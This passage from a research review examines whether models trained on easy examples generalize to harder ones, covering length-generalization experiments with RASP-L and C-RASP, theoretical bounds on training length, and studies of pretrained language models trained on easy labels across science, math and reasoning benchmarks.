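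Chess is the only one of these tasks in which harder problems aren't larger, since every board has 64 squares. The networks with both changes solved 94% of new puzzles at the training difficulty and 83% of slightly harder ones, and Bansal and colleagues found an apparent ceiling in accuracy on much harder puzzles. It is unclear how much these results show. Schwarzschild and colleagues warn that a puzzle's rating may be a poor guide to how much computation it requires. Bansal and colleagues also excluded runs with a training accuracy below 99%, which removed about half of the chess networks.

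Neither paper derived its results from a theory of generalization. Recall came from the observation that people reread a question when they think about it for a long time. *DART* (2026), a more recent paper on training recurrent networks, attributes poor transfer to a severe imbalance between valid and invalid solutions. This explanation resembles the simplicity theorists' worry that too many wrong rules fit small examples.

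### Tests of RASP-L

Unlike these recurrent networks, standard transformers have a fixed number of layers. To test their conjecture about RASP-L, Zhou and colleagues trained transformers on four tasks for which they could write a short RASP-L program and three for which they could not. They counted an answer as correct only if every symbol was right.

| Task | Short program? | Result on longer inputs |
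|---|---|---|
| Counting between two numbers | Yes | Near perfect at length 100 after training up to length 50 |
| Finding the most frequent symbol | Yes | About 50% at length 60 after training only up to length 10 |
| Copying without repeated symbols | Yes | Perfect at length 50 after training up to length 40 |
| Sorting | Yes | Strong at length 50 after training up to length 35 |
| Copying with repeated symbols | None found | Failed |
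| Addition | None found | No better than chance with 5 extra symbols |
| Parity | None found | No better than chance with 5 extra symbols |

All seven results agree with the conjecture, but they are weaker evidence than they look. Other researchers had already shown that transformers trained on short addition or parity problems do badly on longer ones. Zhou and colleagues knew this when they decided which operations RASP-L should forbid, and they forbade operations that addition and parity seem to need. We would therefore expect RASP-L to account for these failures.

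Their experiments with input formats are a better test, because the theory had to predict which changes would help. For addition, they put the same letter in front of digits in the same place, so that 54 + 37 became a5b4 + a3b7. The network could then find the digits to add by matching letters instead of calculating positions. They also had some networks write the answer backward, from the last digit to the first. This makes the program much shorter, because each carry depends only on the digits at that place and the digit the network has just written. When the answer starts with the first digit, the network has to work out all the carries before it can write anything.

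The test used 50-digit sums with the longest possible chain of carries. With letters and reversed answers, most networks got all of these right once their training sums were longer than about 40 digits. With letters alone, none could handle carry chains longer than those in training. For parity, every network that wrote out its running answer got every 50-symbol input right after training on inputs of up to 40 symbols. Zhou and colleagues believe these were the first transformers trained from scratch to show strong length generalization on addition and parity. Earlier work had found that reversing the answers made addition easier, so their prediction about reversal was not entirely new.

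Zhou and colleagues also tested a riskier prediction, on the task of finding the most frequent symbol in the input. Writing out intermediate steps usually helps a language model, but the conjecture implies that it should do harm when the steps take a longer RASP-L program than the answer itself. When networks wrote out steps of this kind, chosen to look natural to a person, they learned more slowly and gave fewer correct final answers on longer inputs, as predicted.

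The conjecture also requires varied training data. In the counting task, networks trained on sequences of many lengths could count well beyond those lengths, but networks trained on sequences of a single length didn't generalize at all, although both could have learned the same short program. Even with varied data, Zhou and colleagues can't predict how far beyond its training lengths a network will succeed.

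If transformers fail at parity because they lack a loop, adding one should help. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) describes transformers that repeat their layers more often for longer problems. It gives looped programs for copying, parity and addition, the three tasks in the lower part of the table, and reports that looped transformers generalize to longer inputs better than the methods it tested them against. Similarly, Schwarzschild and colleagues found that recurrent networks could extend prefix sums, and therefore parity, to longer strings.

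### Tests of C-RASP

C-RASP allows a stricter test because researchers can prove that some tasks have no C-RASP program. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on eight algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. The training inputs had up to 50 symbols, and the test inputs had 101 to 150. For each language, the network had to report after every symbol which symbols the rule allowed next, and a string counted as correct only if the network made no mistakes.

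C-RASP predicted that networks with positional information would succeed on five of the algorithmic tasks and fail on copying with repeated symbols, addition and parity. Huang and colleagues found C-RASP programs for 13 of the 17 languages and proved that the other four had none. They report that the results matched all 25 predictions. A restricted version of C-RASP that ignores position also predicted which algorithmic tasks transformers without positional information could extend to longer inputs.

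In one of the four languages without a C-RASP program, the last symbol other than 2 must be a 0. A person can check this at a glance, and an older type of recurrent network did well on all 17 languages, but transformers failed to generalize on this one. C-RASP programs can count earlier symbols or look back a fixed distance, but that isn't enough to find the most recent 0 or 1 when any number of 2s may follow it.

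Standard measures of complexity predicted the results much less accurately. One common class, the problems that certain very shallow circuits can solve, includes addition and copying, where transformers fail on longer inputs, but excludes finding which of two symbols is in the majority, where they succeed. Dot-depth, which mathematicians use to rank some formal languages by complexity, was no better, since transformers generalized on languages at levels 1 and 12 but failed on some in between. As with polynomial degree, measures of simplicity that ignore how transformers work seem to predict poorly what they learn.

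The weakest part of the design is how Huang and colleagues chose the size and learning rate of their networks. They had noticed that networks with perfect accuracy on training lengths could differ on longer inputs, so they chose the setting with the highest accuracy on lengths 51 to 100 among those that were perfect up to length 50. They reserved lengths 101 to 150 for the final test. This choice required answers to harder problems, which someone with only easy labels wouldn't have. The successes therefore show that transformers can generalize on these tasks with well-chosen settings, but they don't show that a typical transformer will. The failures are more convincing because the networks failed even with this help.

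Another concern is that C-RASP was partly explaining old results, because the 17 languages came from a 2020 study that had already tested transformers on them. But Huang and colleagues hadn't picked the languages to suit their theory. They also added a new task, finding the majority symbol in several interleaved sequences, and the theory correctly predicted that networks would succeed at it. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* later extended the range to networks trained on strings of up to 200 symbols and tested on strings of up to 500. The difference between languages inside and outside C-RASP persisted across random starting weights.

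### How long the training examples must be

Since 2025, several papers have tried to determine how long the training strings must be, which the C-RASP theorem leaves unspecified. In *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025) start from the idea that a network often treats a long string in nearly the same way as some short one. For example, a network that finds the majority symbol by averaging over the whole input gets the same average from a string with 600 a's and 400 b's as from one with three a's and two b's. Suppose the trained network is right on every short string, and every long string has a short one that both the trained network and a correct network treat in nearly the same way. Then the trained network must be nearly right on long strings too.

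For idealized transformers with one layer, Izzo and colleagues prove that a sufficient training length N grows no faster than

max{ 2^(p/γ), L²Δ⁷|Σ|⁶τ² / ε² }

up to a constant factor. Here p is the number of bits of precision and γ is the smallest gap between two different attention scores, which determine how much weight the network gives to each earlier symbol. L measures the size of the weights, Δ is the period after which positional information repeats, |Σ| is the number of different symbols, τ is how far back the network can look by position alone, and ε is the error allowed.

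The bound grows quickly, and doubling the number of symbols multiplies its second term by 64. With 16 bits of precision and a gap of 1, the first term is 65,536, whereas the networks in the experiments by Zhou and colleagues needed training lengths of about 35 to 60 to do well on somewhat longer inputs. The comparison is loose, because the bound has an unstated constant and covers inputs of any length. The bound is more useful for predicting which factors raise or lower the required training length than for estimating that length. Izzo and colleagues report that their experiments agree with the bound qualitatively, in that more complex tasks need richer training data.

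Training inputs can be far shorter if the learner always picks the simplest program that fits them. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) proves that, for a simple class of one-layer C-RASP programs, their length must be on the order of T², where T is the largest whole number in the correct program. Doubling T would therefore require inputs about four times as long. But this again assumes an ideal learner, and nobody knows how closely ordinary training resembles one.

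More general results are less favorable. According to Zetzsche and colleagues, the bound on training length for a finite-precision version of C-RASP is exponential and tight, so no proof could improve it much. They say this seems at odds with experiments, in which transformers generalize rather quickly. They get a much smaller, polynomial bound by measuring strings in compressed form, where a long training example can have a very short description. For example, "ab" repeated 500 times describes a string of 1,000 symbols.

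*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) argues that model size and the amount of training data don't predict length generalization, although they do predict a language model's average error in predicting text. It cites growing evidence that neither a larger model nor more examples is the critical factor in many cases. The length of the examples may matter more. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) proves that two transformers of fixed precision that agree on all strings up to a certain length agree on all longer ones. It also derives bounds for limited samples of training strings and concludes that a few long strings can be more useful than many short ones. If anything similar holds for exam questions, a few reliable labels on hard questions could be as useful as many on easy ones.

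### How the theories did

These experiments have a major advantage over tests of pretrained models because the networks can't have succeeded by remembering the test. Bansal and colleagues, for example, trained on none of the 2^512 possible strings of 512 bits. But the tasks are far from the questions people would want a model to answer. All of them except chess have an exact procedure that works at every size, and the networks had plenty of data to find it. The smallest training set in the recurrent experiments had 10,000 examples, and Zhou, Huang and their colleagues generated new examples throughout training. These experiments therefore don't test the prediction that a few dozen easy labels can't make an untrained network competent at college-level questions, or any prediction about school grades.

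Within these limits, the extrapolation theories correctly predicted which tasks transformers could extend to longer inputs. The main known exception is parity with at most 50 ones, for which a program exists but is long. Zhou and colleagues also used their theory to turn failures into successes by changing the format. However, the theories predicted only success or failure, not accuracy. The new bounds are quantitative but too loose to predict how an actual network will perform at a given length.

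The evidence for simplicity theories is favorable but more limited. The strongest comes from the tests of RASP-L, which is itself a simplicity theory. There is also some support for the prediction that transfer works better from hard to easy. Recurrent networks that Schwarzschild and colleagues trained on 44-bit strings solved every 16-bit test string, and needed only four iterations, compared with ten in training. But nobody ran the matching experiment from 16 bits to 44, so the size of the difference is unknown. The sudden failure between 33×33 and 59×59 mazes looks like the result of a shortcut that stopped working, although Bansal and colleagues didn't identify one.

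Shift theory does worst, mainly because it explains so little about the differences between networks. The accuracy of feed-forward networks fell as the strings got longer, as the looser form of the theory predicts. But after the same training on 32-bit strings, recurrent networks with both changes still scored 97% on 512-bit strings, down from 99.96% on 48-bit strings. The strings were the same for both kinds of network, so no measure of the distance between short and long strings could account for both results. Ben-David and colleagues' divergence also depends on which rules a network can learn, so it might differ between architectures. But adding the progressive loss to networks with recall raised accuracy on 59×59 mazes from 83% to 97% without changing the architecture or the data. The shift bound gives no reason to expect this improvement, though the improvement doesn't contradict it.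 None of the four main experimental papers compares its accuracies with a calculated shift bound or Occam bound, so the numerical predictions of both theories are still largely untested on easy-to-hard problems.

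## Pretrained models trained only on easy examples

Unlike the small networks in those experiments, a language model has already trained on text about physics, arithmetic, trivia and many other subjects before it sees any labeled questions. Hase and colleagues found that for such models, it often matters surprisingly little whether the labeled questions are easy or hard.

### Easy labels against hard labels

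Hase and colleagues used four sets of questions. ARC has 4,521 multiple-choice science questions from grades 3 to 8 in American schools. They took another 1,746 high-school and college questions in mathematics, physics, biology, chemistry and computer science from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers many subjects. StrategyQA has 2,290 yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop. GSM8K has 8,792 word problems without answer options, so guessing almost never works.

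The correlations between their seven measures of difficulty are fairly low. Still, Llama-2-70b did worse on harder questions by nearly every measure, so the measures seem to capture real differences in difficulty. Six describe difficulty for humans. The seventh is based on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which let the researchers check whether a 70-billion-parameter model generalizes to questions that weaker models find hard. This resembles people supervising a model that knows more than they do.

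For in-context learning, the prompt contained 10 examples for ARC and MMLU and 8 for StrategyQA and GSM8K, since adding more improved results little. The fine-tuning method, QLoRA, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller number of added ones. Fine-tuning on the 160 training examples usually took only 12 updates. For StrategyQA and GSM8K, the prompts and fine-tuning data mostly included written reasoning, and the model wrote out its reasoning before answering.

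With examples in the prompt, Llama-2-70b had an SGR between 72% and 100% on hard questions in all six main comparisons. On ARC, the SGR was between 96% and 100%, whether difficulty was measured by school grade, an expert's rating or the kind of thinking a question requires. Fine-tuning also gave an SGR between 70% and 100% on ARC, MMLU and StrategyQA.

These results were surprising because earlier studies had found that hard examples worked better. Hase and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which BERT, an early pretrained language model, did worse on commonsense questions after training on easy examples than after training on hard ones. They also cite a 2023 study in which GPT-3 models did better on StrategyQA and GSM8K when the examples in the prompt took many steps. The conflict is smaller than it looks, because hard examples can be better than easy ones while easy ones still provide 80%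 of the benefit.

Hase and colleagues call their results statistically significant, but on hard MMLU and StrategyQA questions, a test of whether the SGR differs from zero gave p = 0.079, above the usual 0.05 threshold. Testing on questions of every difficulty gives more precise estimates (100% ± 27 points for MMLU and 87% ± 32 for StrategyQA), but many of those questions are easy. The strongest evidence therefore comes from ARC, where "hard" means eighth grade. Llama-2-70b already answered 86% of ARC questions correctly with no examples and 92% with ten, so the best-measured result concerns an improvement of only six points.

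The models are also old. Llama-2 (in three sizes and a chat version), Qwen-72b and Mixtral-8x7b all came out in 2023. Size made little difference to the SGR, which was close to 100% on college-level MMLU questions for Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. This is mildly reassuring if the worry is that hard labels become more necessary as models grow, but the interval for the largest model was wide enough to allow for a substantial trend.

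### Wider gaps and longer problems

To widen the difficulty gap, Hase and colleagues still tested on college questions but replaced the high-school examples with easier ones from ARC. With examples in the prompt, the SGR was 97% for high-school questions, 74% for eighth-grade questions and 57% for third-grade questions. Ten third-grade science questions therefore gave the model more than half the benefit of ten college questions.

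The drop from 97% to 74% is hard to interpret because the examples changed from MMLU to ARC as well as from high school to eighth grade. The drop from 74% to 57% is easier to interpret because both sets of examples came from ARC. This second drop is small compared with the uncertainty in any single SGR on these college questions, although part of that uncertainty comes from the denominator that both values share and would move them together. A decline also appeared with linear probes and fine-tuning once the gap was large enough. Within individual datasets, training on easy examples was usually only slightly worse than training on medium ones.

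After fine-tuning, easy-to-hard generalization was worse on GSM8K, where difficulty means the number of steps, than on the other three datasets. Hase and colleagues point out that training on easy examples worked about as well as training on hard ones when the test covered GSM8K problems of all difficulties. This is because models trained on easy examples did better on the easy and medium problems, which doesn't help someone who needs answers to the hard ones.

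On GSM8K, too, a high SGR can go with poor performance. With examples in the prompt, easy supervision gave an SGR of 79% (± 60 points) on hard problems, but Llama-2-70b solved only 24% to 28% of those problems, whether the examples were easy, medium or hard. Hase and colleagues make a similar point about earlier work in which GPT-3.5 struggled with problems that took more steps than its fine-tuning examples. Such failures are compatible with a high SGR because SGR can be high even when neither easy nor hard supervision works well.

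### Did the models only learn the format?

Worked examples might help a model mainly by showing it how to set out an answer. If so, an SGR near 100% would be little evidence that the model had learned science from them.

To test whether the examples in a prompt help only by showing the format, Hase and colleagues had ChatGPT write trivial questions in the same format as the real ones. One asks what color the sky is when it's sunny and offers grey, blue, black and orange. They prompted Llama-2-70b and Mixtral with 10 such questions for MMLU and 8 for StrategyQA, and compared the results with those from real easy and hard examples. Accuracy on hard questions depended on the difficulty of the examples, which it shouldn't have if only the format mattered. In three of the four combinations of model and dataset, the best kind of prompt beat the others by a statistically significant margin.

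This shows that format doesn't explain everything, but not how much it does explain. The trivial questions still have correct answers, so they are extremely easy examples, and a model could learn from them to answer truthfully. The control also left out GSM8K, where format probably matters most because the model has to write a whole solution. Under any explanation, it is odd that hard StrategyQA examples didn't help Llama-2-70b at all with hard StrategyQA questions in this test, which didn't use written reasoning.

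### When easy labels are the better buy

If easy and hard labels are about equally useful, people should collect whichever is cheaper. Hase and colleagues compared the two on equal budgets, using linear probes trained on 10 to 320 examples. They assumed that a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one, so they compared 40 easy examples with 20 hard ones, for instance. More often than not, the easy examples gave higher accuracy on hard questions.

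Hase and colleagues then assumed equal numbers of easy and hard examples, but twice as many labeling errors in the hard ones. On MMLU, training on the easy examples worked better once 10% of their labels and 20% of the hard examples' labels were wrong. Error rates like these are realistic. They cite estimates that experts correctly answer about 90% of MMLU questions and at most 72% of the difficult graduate-level science questions in the GPQA benchmark.

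The simulated errors were presumably random. Burns and colleagues found systematic errors more harmful, so this test may understate the advantage of easy labels if experts' mistakes follow a pattern.

### The elicitation hypothesis

Hase and colleagues hypothesize that easy examples bring out knowledge and skills the model already has, and that this works in much the same way however hard the question is. Researchers call this kind of training elicitation, to distinguish it from training that adds an ability.

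They suggest, based on a 2023 paper by Marks and Tegmark, that a model's internal activations may represent whether a statement is true, and may do so in a similar way for "ice is frozen water" and for a claim about quantum mechanics. A few easy examples would then be enough to get the model to answer according to that representation. Hard examples would have the same effect, which would explain why they add so little.

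If this is right, easy supervision can't correct gaps or errors in what a model has learned about a subject. The MMLU results fit this prediction. Ten examples of mixed difficulty raised Llama-2-70b's accuracy on questions of all difficulties only from 48% to 57%.

The hypothesis explains the main result well, but it came after the result and is difficult to test on the same data. Taken literally, it predicts that the difficulty gap shouldn't matter, but the decline from 74% to 57% suggests it matters somewhat. It also can't predict how many hard questions a model will answer correctly unless there is another way to measure the model's knowledge. Hase and colleagues couldn't rule out that the model had memorized the test answers during pretraining, which might produce the same pattern.

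### Competition mathematics

Sun and colleagues tested models on writing full solutions to competition problems, which is harder than recognizing the right answer to a multiple-choice question. They fine-tuned the 7- and 34-billion-parameter versions of Llemma, a language model for mathematics. The training data contained solutions generated by GPT-4 (in the PRM800K collection) and ChatGPT (in MetaMATH).

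On MetaMATH, the 34B model reached 32.2% after training on only easy problems (levels 1 to 3) and 35.4% after training on all five levels. The difference amounts to 16 of the 500 test problems. Because the test covers all five levels, these scores don't show how much of the difference came from hard problems. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to easy-only training, since levels 1 to 3 make up only about 45% of the competition problems and the fully trained model therefore had more problems to learn from as well as harder ones.

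For the 7B model, Sun and colleagues report accuracy on hard problems separately and add a model trained only on hard problems.

| 7B model fine-tuned on | PRM800K: all test problems | PRM800K: hard only | MetaMATH: all test problems | MetaMATH: hard only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All levels | 20.6% | 9.9% | 31.4% | 13.7% |
| Easy problems | 19.8% | 12.2% | 30.0% | 14.9% |
| Hard problems | 18.4% | 13.0% | 30.4% | 15.3% |

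On hard problems, the model with only easy solutions did slightly better than the model with solutions at every level. But judging from the accuracies, the test had only about 260 hard problems, so the difference between 14.9% and 15.3% is one problem, and the difference between 13.7% and 14.9% is three. The safest conclusion is that all three kinds of training left the model about equally bad at hard problems.

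The benefit of adding hard data also seems to depend on the quality of the solutions. For the 34B model, full training was only 0.8 points better than easy-only training on PRM800K, compared with 3.2 points on MetaMATH. Sun and colleagues suspect that the model learned little more than a format from the lower-quality PRM800K solutions, but learned how to solve problems from the better MetaMATH ones. If so, easy and hard data are interchangeable mainly when the model learns very little from training. This would fit the elicitation hypothesis but limit its scope, because hard labels would be useful again whenever a model has something new to learn.

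### Evaluators trained on easy problems

The models discussed so far are generators, which produce answers. Sun and colleagues also trained models on easy solutions to be evaluators, which score answers, and they were more interested in this use. They reasoned that checking a solution is easier than finding one. A level 5 problem may require an unusual idea, but many of the steps in its written solution are ordinary algebra that also occurs at level 2.

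Some of their evaluators learned to predict whether a whole solution is correct, others learned to judge each step, and the best one on PRM800K learned both. In tests with equal numbers of right and wrong examples, it correctly judged about 80% of steps and 74% of complete solutions, so it was useful but far from reliable.

The simplest way to use an evaluator is to have the generator write many solutions to a problem and let the evaluator help choose between them. Majority voting picks the most common answer, while weighted voting counts each solution in proportion to the evaluator's score and picks the answer with the highest total. One level 5 problem asks for the length of a hallway that a robot travels in 90 seconds, given that it takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometer. Of the sampled solutions, 139 gave the wrong answer of 36 meters and only 99 gave the right answer of 10 meters. The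 evaluator gave low scores to solutions that had mixed up the units, so the wrong answer's total score was 11.3 and the right answer's was 23.7, and weighted voting got the problem right. Sun and colleagues selected this example to show how the method can help.

Across the whole test, weighted voting consistently beat majority voting, and its advantage was larger on hard problems. The 34B model reached 52.5% with 1,024 solutions per problem, compared with 46.0% for majority voting over 256 solutions, even though both the generator and the evaluator had trained only on levels 1 to 3. However, the evaluator can't help when the generator writes no correct solution, which happened on many level 5 problems even with a large number of attempts.

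The method also worked for programming. Sun and colleagues trained a 34B version of Code Llama on introductory problems and tested it on harder ones of the kind used in job interviews and competitions. With a single attempt, it fully solved 6% of the interview problems, compared with 5% for a model trained on all levels. The easy-trained model solved 10.7% of them when an evaluator trained on introductory problems chose the best of 16 attempts. With the same selection method, it solved 3 out of 100 competition problems.

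An evaluator can also provide the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model tries problems and training makes highly scored solutions more likely. This lets the model practice on hard problems without supplied answers. The 7B model trained this way reached 34.0% with MetaMATH, one point above the best earlier result, which had used labels from all levels. Most of the improvement came on easy problems, where accuracy rose from 44.1% to 53.8%. Accuracy on hard problems rose only from 14.9% to 16.0%, or about three problems. Another reinforcement learning method reached the same figures by practicing on easy problems alone.

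Sun and colleagues chose when to stop reinforcement learning by checking accuracy on 500 validation problems drawn from all five difficulty levels, so their design also relied on answers to harder problems, as the C-RASP experiments by Huang and colleagues did.

### Training only on hard problems

Training only on hard problems gave the highest accuracy on hard problems in supervised fine-tuning, though only by a problem or two, but it lowered accuracy in reinforcement learning. Sun and colleagues started from the 7B model that had trained on easy PRM800K solutions and solved 12.2% of hard problems. They then rewarded it for correct final answers, using the PPO algorithm. Training on easy problems raised its accuracy on hard ones to 14.1%, while training on hard problems lowered it to 9.2%. Training on all levels, with answers for every problem, gave 10.7%. Training on hard problems probably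 failed because a model that solves one hard problem in eight seldom earns a reward, so it has little to learn from.

*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) reports a related result for on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers and a teacher model supplies the training signal. Very easy and very hard problems both had some value, but students trained only on grade-school problems, or only on extremely hard ones, generally did worse than students trained on a varied mixture.

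### Harder problems and unfamiliar notation

Both types of training considered so far change the difficulty of the questions but mostly keep their form the same. Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) changed the form in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* Their main task is to find the shortest time a job can take when some steps can happen in parallel. For example, if a salad takes 30 minutes to prepare, the dressing takes 10 and combining them takes 5, the answer is 35 minutes. They wrote each problem as ordinary prose, as a graph of steps and dependencies, and as Python code with its inputs. The same procedure solves all three versions.

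They trained versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and OLMo 2 with up to 8 billion parameters, using four methods:

- fine-tuning on final answers alone;
- fine-tuning on correct reasoning written by a stronger model;
- fine-tuning on the model's own correct reasoning;
- reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers.

Lin and colleagues trained the Qwen models on the 802 problems whose graphs had at most 14 steps and connections in total, then tested them on larger problems in the same notation. Every method except fine-tuning on final answers alone improved performance on the larger problems, but accuracy still fell as the problems grew.

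Changing the notation hurt performance much more. Models trained only on graphs or code showed little or no improvement on the same kind of problem in prose, and some got worse. In one example, a model trained on graphs had to plan a fishing trip where buying a rod and buying bait took five minutes each and could happen at the same time. It added up all the times and answered 85 minutes instead of 80. Larger models didn't transfer noticeably better.

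The graph training was still useful. When the smallest Qwen model trained first on graphs and then on prose, it solved 78% of the prose problems, compared with 70% after the same amount of training on prose alone. It seems to have learned something general from the graphs that it could apply to prose only after some training on prose.

These models date from 2024, and neither of the 2026 papers compares easy with hard labels as Hase and colleagues did, so the papers don't show whether an SGR of 70–100% is still typical of the strongest models. Even for older models, Kordi and colleagues found that generalization across difficulty levels is often limited.

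### How the theories fare on pretrained models

The prediction that a few dozen easy labels can't make a learner competent on college-level questions is about learners that start from scratch, so these experiments don't test it. But it fails when applied to language models, since ten third-grade questions helped Llama-2-70b answer college science questions.

The Occam bound helps little with the linear probes. The probe for Llama-2-70b has 16,384 weights. Even at one bit per weight, and with all 160 training questions answered correctly, the bound would guarantee only that the error is at most 596%. The probes work anyway, presumably because pretraining has arranged the activations so that a good rule is easy to find.

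Shift theory gets some support, since its looser form predicts that transfer weakens as the difficulty gap widens, and it did, mildly. Simplicity theory predicts that accuracy holds until the shortcuts stop working and then drops, but the data points are too few and noisy to distinguish this from a gradual decline. Shift theory can also explain the failure to transfer from code to prose, because the two look so different, but third-grade and college questions look different too, and transfer between them mostly worked. To predict both results, the theory would need a measure of distance that treats a change of notation as larger than a change of eight or more school grades, and none of these papers calculates one.

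Extrapolation theory doesn't cover difficulty measured by school grade, so the ARC and MMLU results aren't evidence for or against it. Where difficulty means the number of steps, the theory at least correctly suggests where generalization might be weak. With examples in the prompt, StrategyQA and GSM8K had the lowest SGRs, and GSM8K was the weakest case under fine-tuning. However, their intervals are wide, and nobody has established whether a single short program could solve word problems of every length. In the planning task, one algorithm does work for every size, and the models improved on larger problems without mastering them. A theory that predicts only success or failure doesn't account for this partial success.

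The evidence doesn't support simplicity theory's prediction that hard examples teach more than easy ones. Hase and colleagues found that, on easy test questions, training on hard examples worked better for some datasets and training on easy examples worked better for others. Sun and colleagues also got mixed results. Their figures imply that with PRM800K, a 7B model trained on hard problems solved about 24% of easy ones, compared with 28% for a model trained on easy problems, but with MetaMATH the model trained on hard problems did better, by 47% to 44%. None of the experiments used easy questions with a known shortcut that fails on hard ones, so the theory's central claim, that a learner adopts a shortcut whenever the easy examples allow one, remains untested for these models.

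## Pretrained models tested across ten levels of difficulty

An experiment with two or three groups of questions can show that easy examples help with hard questions, but not how far the help extends. Kordi and colleagues therefore divided each of six datasets into ten levels of difficulty, trained models on one level at a time, and tested them on the other nine. Their results are much less encouraging than those of Hase and colleagues. Training helped mostly at nearby levels, and it sometimes made models perform worse than before at distant ones.

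### Grading questions by how models answer them

To grade the questions, Kordi and colleagues used item response theory, a set of statistical methods that exam boards use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of students from the same answers. Here language models took the place of the students. The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each language model a single number for ability, θ, and each question a single number for difficulty, β. The probability of a correct answer is then:

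P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

A language model's chance of answering a question correctly depends only on its ability minus the question's difficulty. A model with an ability of 1 has an 88% chance on a question of difficulty −1, because 1/(1 + e^(−2)) is 0.88. Its chance is 50% on a question of difficulty 1 and 12% on one of difficulty 3. The fitting procedure searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the data on which models got which questions right.

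The answers came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public website that had already run thousands of models on the same tests.

| Dataset | Content | Questions | Questions per level | Models used for grading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | School science | 1,170 | 117 | 5,611 |
| BBH | Varied reasoning puzzles | 5,250 | 525 | 4,354 |
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | 1,319 | about 132 | 5,870 |
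| MMLU-Pro | Academic subjects | 12,032 | about 1,203 | 4,359 |
| MATH | Competition problems, level 5 only | 1,324 | about 132 | 4,437 |
| MuSR | Long stories, such as murder mysteries | 756 | about 76 | 4,433 |

The grading seems reliable. When Kordi and colleagues repeated it with a random quarter of the models, the order of the questions hardly changed. Two newer Qwen3 models, whose answers weren't used in the grading, also did worse as the levels rose. A manual check of the hardest GSM8K level found only five errors, so the hardest questions weren't just ones with wrong answer keys. The choice of the Rasch model probably matters little, because when every language model answers every question, it ranks the questions by how many language models got each one right.

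### Training on one level at a time

Kordi and colleagues trained seven Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. All were instruction-tuned, meaning they had already been fine-tuned to follow instructions and answer questions. Each training run updated all of a model's weights over five passes through the questions from a single level. With seven models, six datasets and ten levels, there were 420 runs. The researchers then compared each trained model with its own zero-shot baseline.

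Gains were largest at the levels next to the training level. They shrank as the difficulty gap widened and eventually turned into losses, whether the test questions were harder or easier than the training questions. The pattern was similar for small and large models, but its strength varied between datasets:

- On MMLU-Pro, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model did well on other easy questions after training on the easiest level, but its results got worse quickly from the sixth level up.
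- On BBH, training on the hardest questions lowered accuracy on the easy ones.
- On GSM8K, the Qwen models improved moderately across levels, while the Llama models showed no improvement at most levels.
- On ARC, accuracy barely changed, whatever the training and test levels.

A single result on one of the smaller datasets is weak evidence. With 117 questions and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is nearly 4 points, and for MuSR it is almost 6 points when accuracy is near 50%. Kordi and colleagues also used only one random seed. MMLU-Pro provides the best evidence because its levels have about 1,200 questions each, which keeps the standard error to at most 1.4 points. Two other datasets had fewer than 55 questions per level, and the models learned so little from them that the researchers left them out of the main results.

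The levels may also differ in the kinds of puzzle they contain. BBH includes many kinds, and one question from its easiest level asks for the value of "(not True) and True and False". If some kinds are easier than others, a model trained on the hardest level has practiced different kinds of puzzle as well as harder ones, which could account for some of its losses on the easy ones.

On MATH, training on the dataset's own answers or solutions pushed every model well below its zero-shot baseline, so Kordi and colleagues replaced the original solutions with correct ones written by a Qwen or Llama model where they could. They presumably got fewer correct solutions for the hardest problems. If so, the hardest levels kept more of the original solutions, and a model trained on those levels might do badly for that reason alone.

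### Hard for people and hard for models

Kordi and colleagues also compared their levels with human measures of difficulty, using a rank correlation that is 1 when two measures put the questions in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. On ARC, school grade and expert ratings had only weak positive correlations with model difficulty. On MMLU-Pro, most human measures had no correlation with it or a negative one. The highest correlation they report is 0.56, for answer length in MATH, followed by 0.49 for the number of reasoning steps in GSM8K. (In an appendix caption, they leave out the 0.56 and give 0.49 as the highest.) Neither measure correlates positively with model difficulty on every dataset. The correlation is −0.08 for the number of steps in MATH and −0.28 for answer length in MMLU-Pro.

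One third-grade question in the hardest level of ARC asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. Models with 70 billion parameters or more got it wrong. By contrast, a postgraduate question about "High Power Impulse Magnetron Sputtering", a way of depositing thin films, was among the easiest in its dataset. The right option contains the phrase "short, intense plasma pulses", so a model could pick it by matching words.

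The mismatch may be smaller than these correlations suggest. All the MATH problems come from the hardest of the five human levels, and a correlation is usually weaker when one of the measures covers only a narrow range. Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Easy2Hard-Bench*, found much better agreement. They showed people pairs of questions from GSM8K, ARC and a commonsense test called Winogrande, asked which was harder, and concluded that the majority's choices agreed well with difficulty scores calculated from models' answers. But many participants couldn't easily rank the ARC and Winogrande pairs. According to Kordi and colleagues, Ding, Deng and colleagues had also selected the models whose rankings best matched human judgments, which would make some of the agreement automatic.

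Asking a model to estimate human difficulty doesn't solve the problem. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) reports that all the language models it tested struggled to identify the hard questions on a large reading and writing test. GPT 5.4 tended to rate questions as easier than they were for test takers.

Kordi and colleagues conclude that human measures of difficulty are poorly suited to studying language models. But how hard people find a question still determines whether they can label it. Poor transfer between levels of model difficulty also doesn't show that training on questions people find easy will fail.

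### Why these results differ from the earlier ones

The difference between the human and model difficulty scales could explain much of the disagreement with Hase and colleagues. If human and model difficulty were unrelated, a set of fifth-grade science questions would contain questions from all ten levels of model difficulty. A model trained on that set would have seen questions close in model difficulty to every test question, even if the test came from college exams. Transfer could then be broad on the human scale even if it were narrow on the model scale. Kordi and colleagues offer a similar explanation, and add that their ten levels allow for wider gaps in difficulty than a split into two or three groups.

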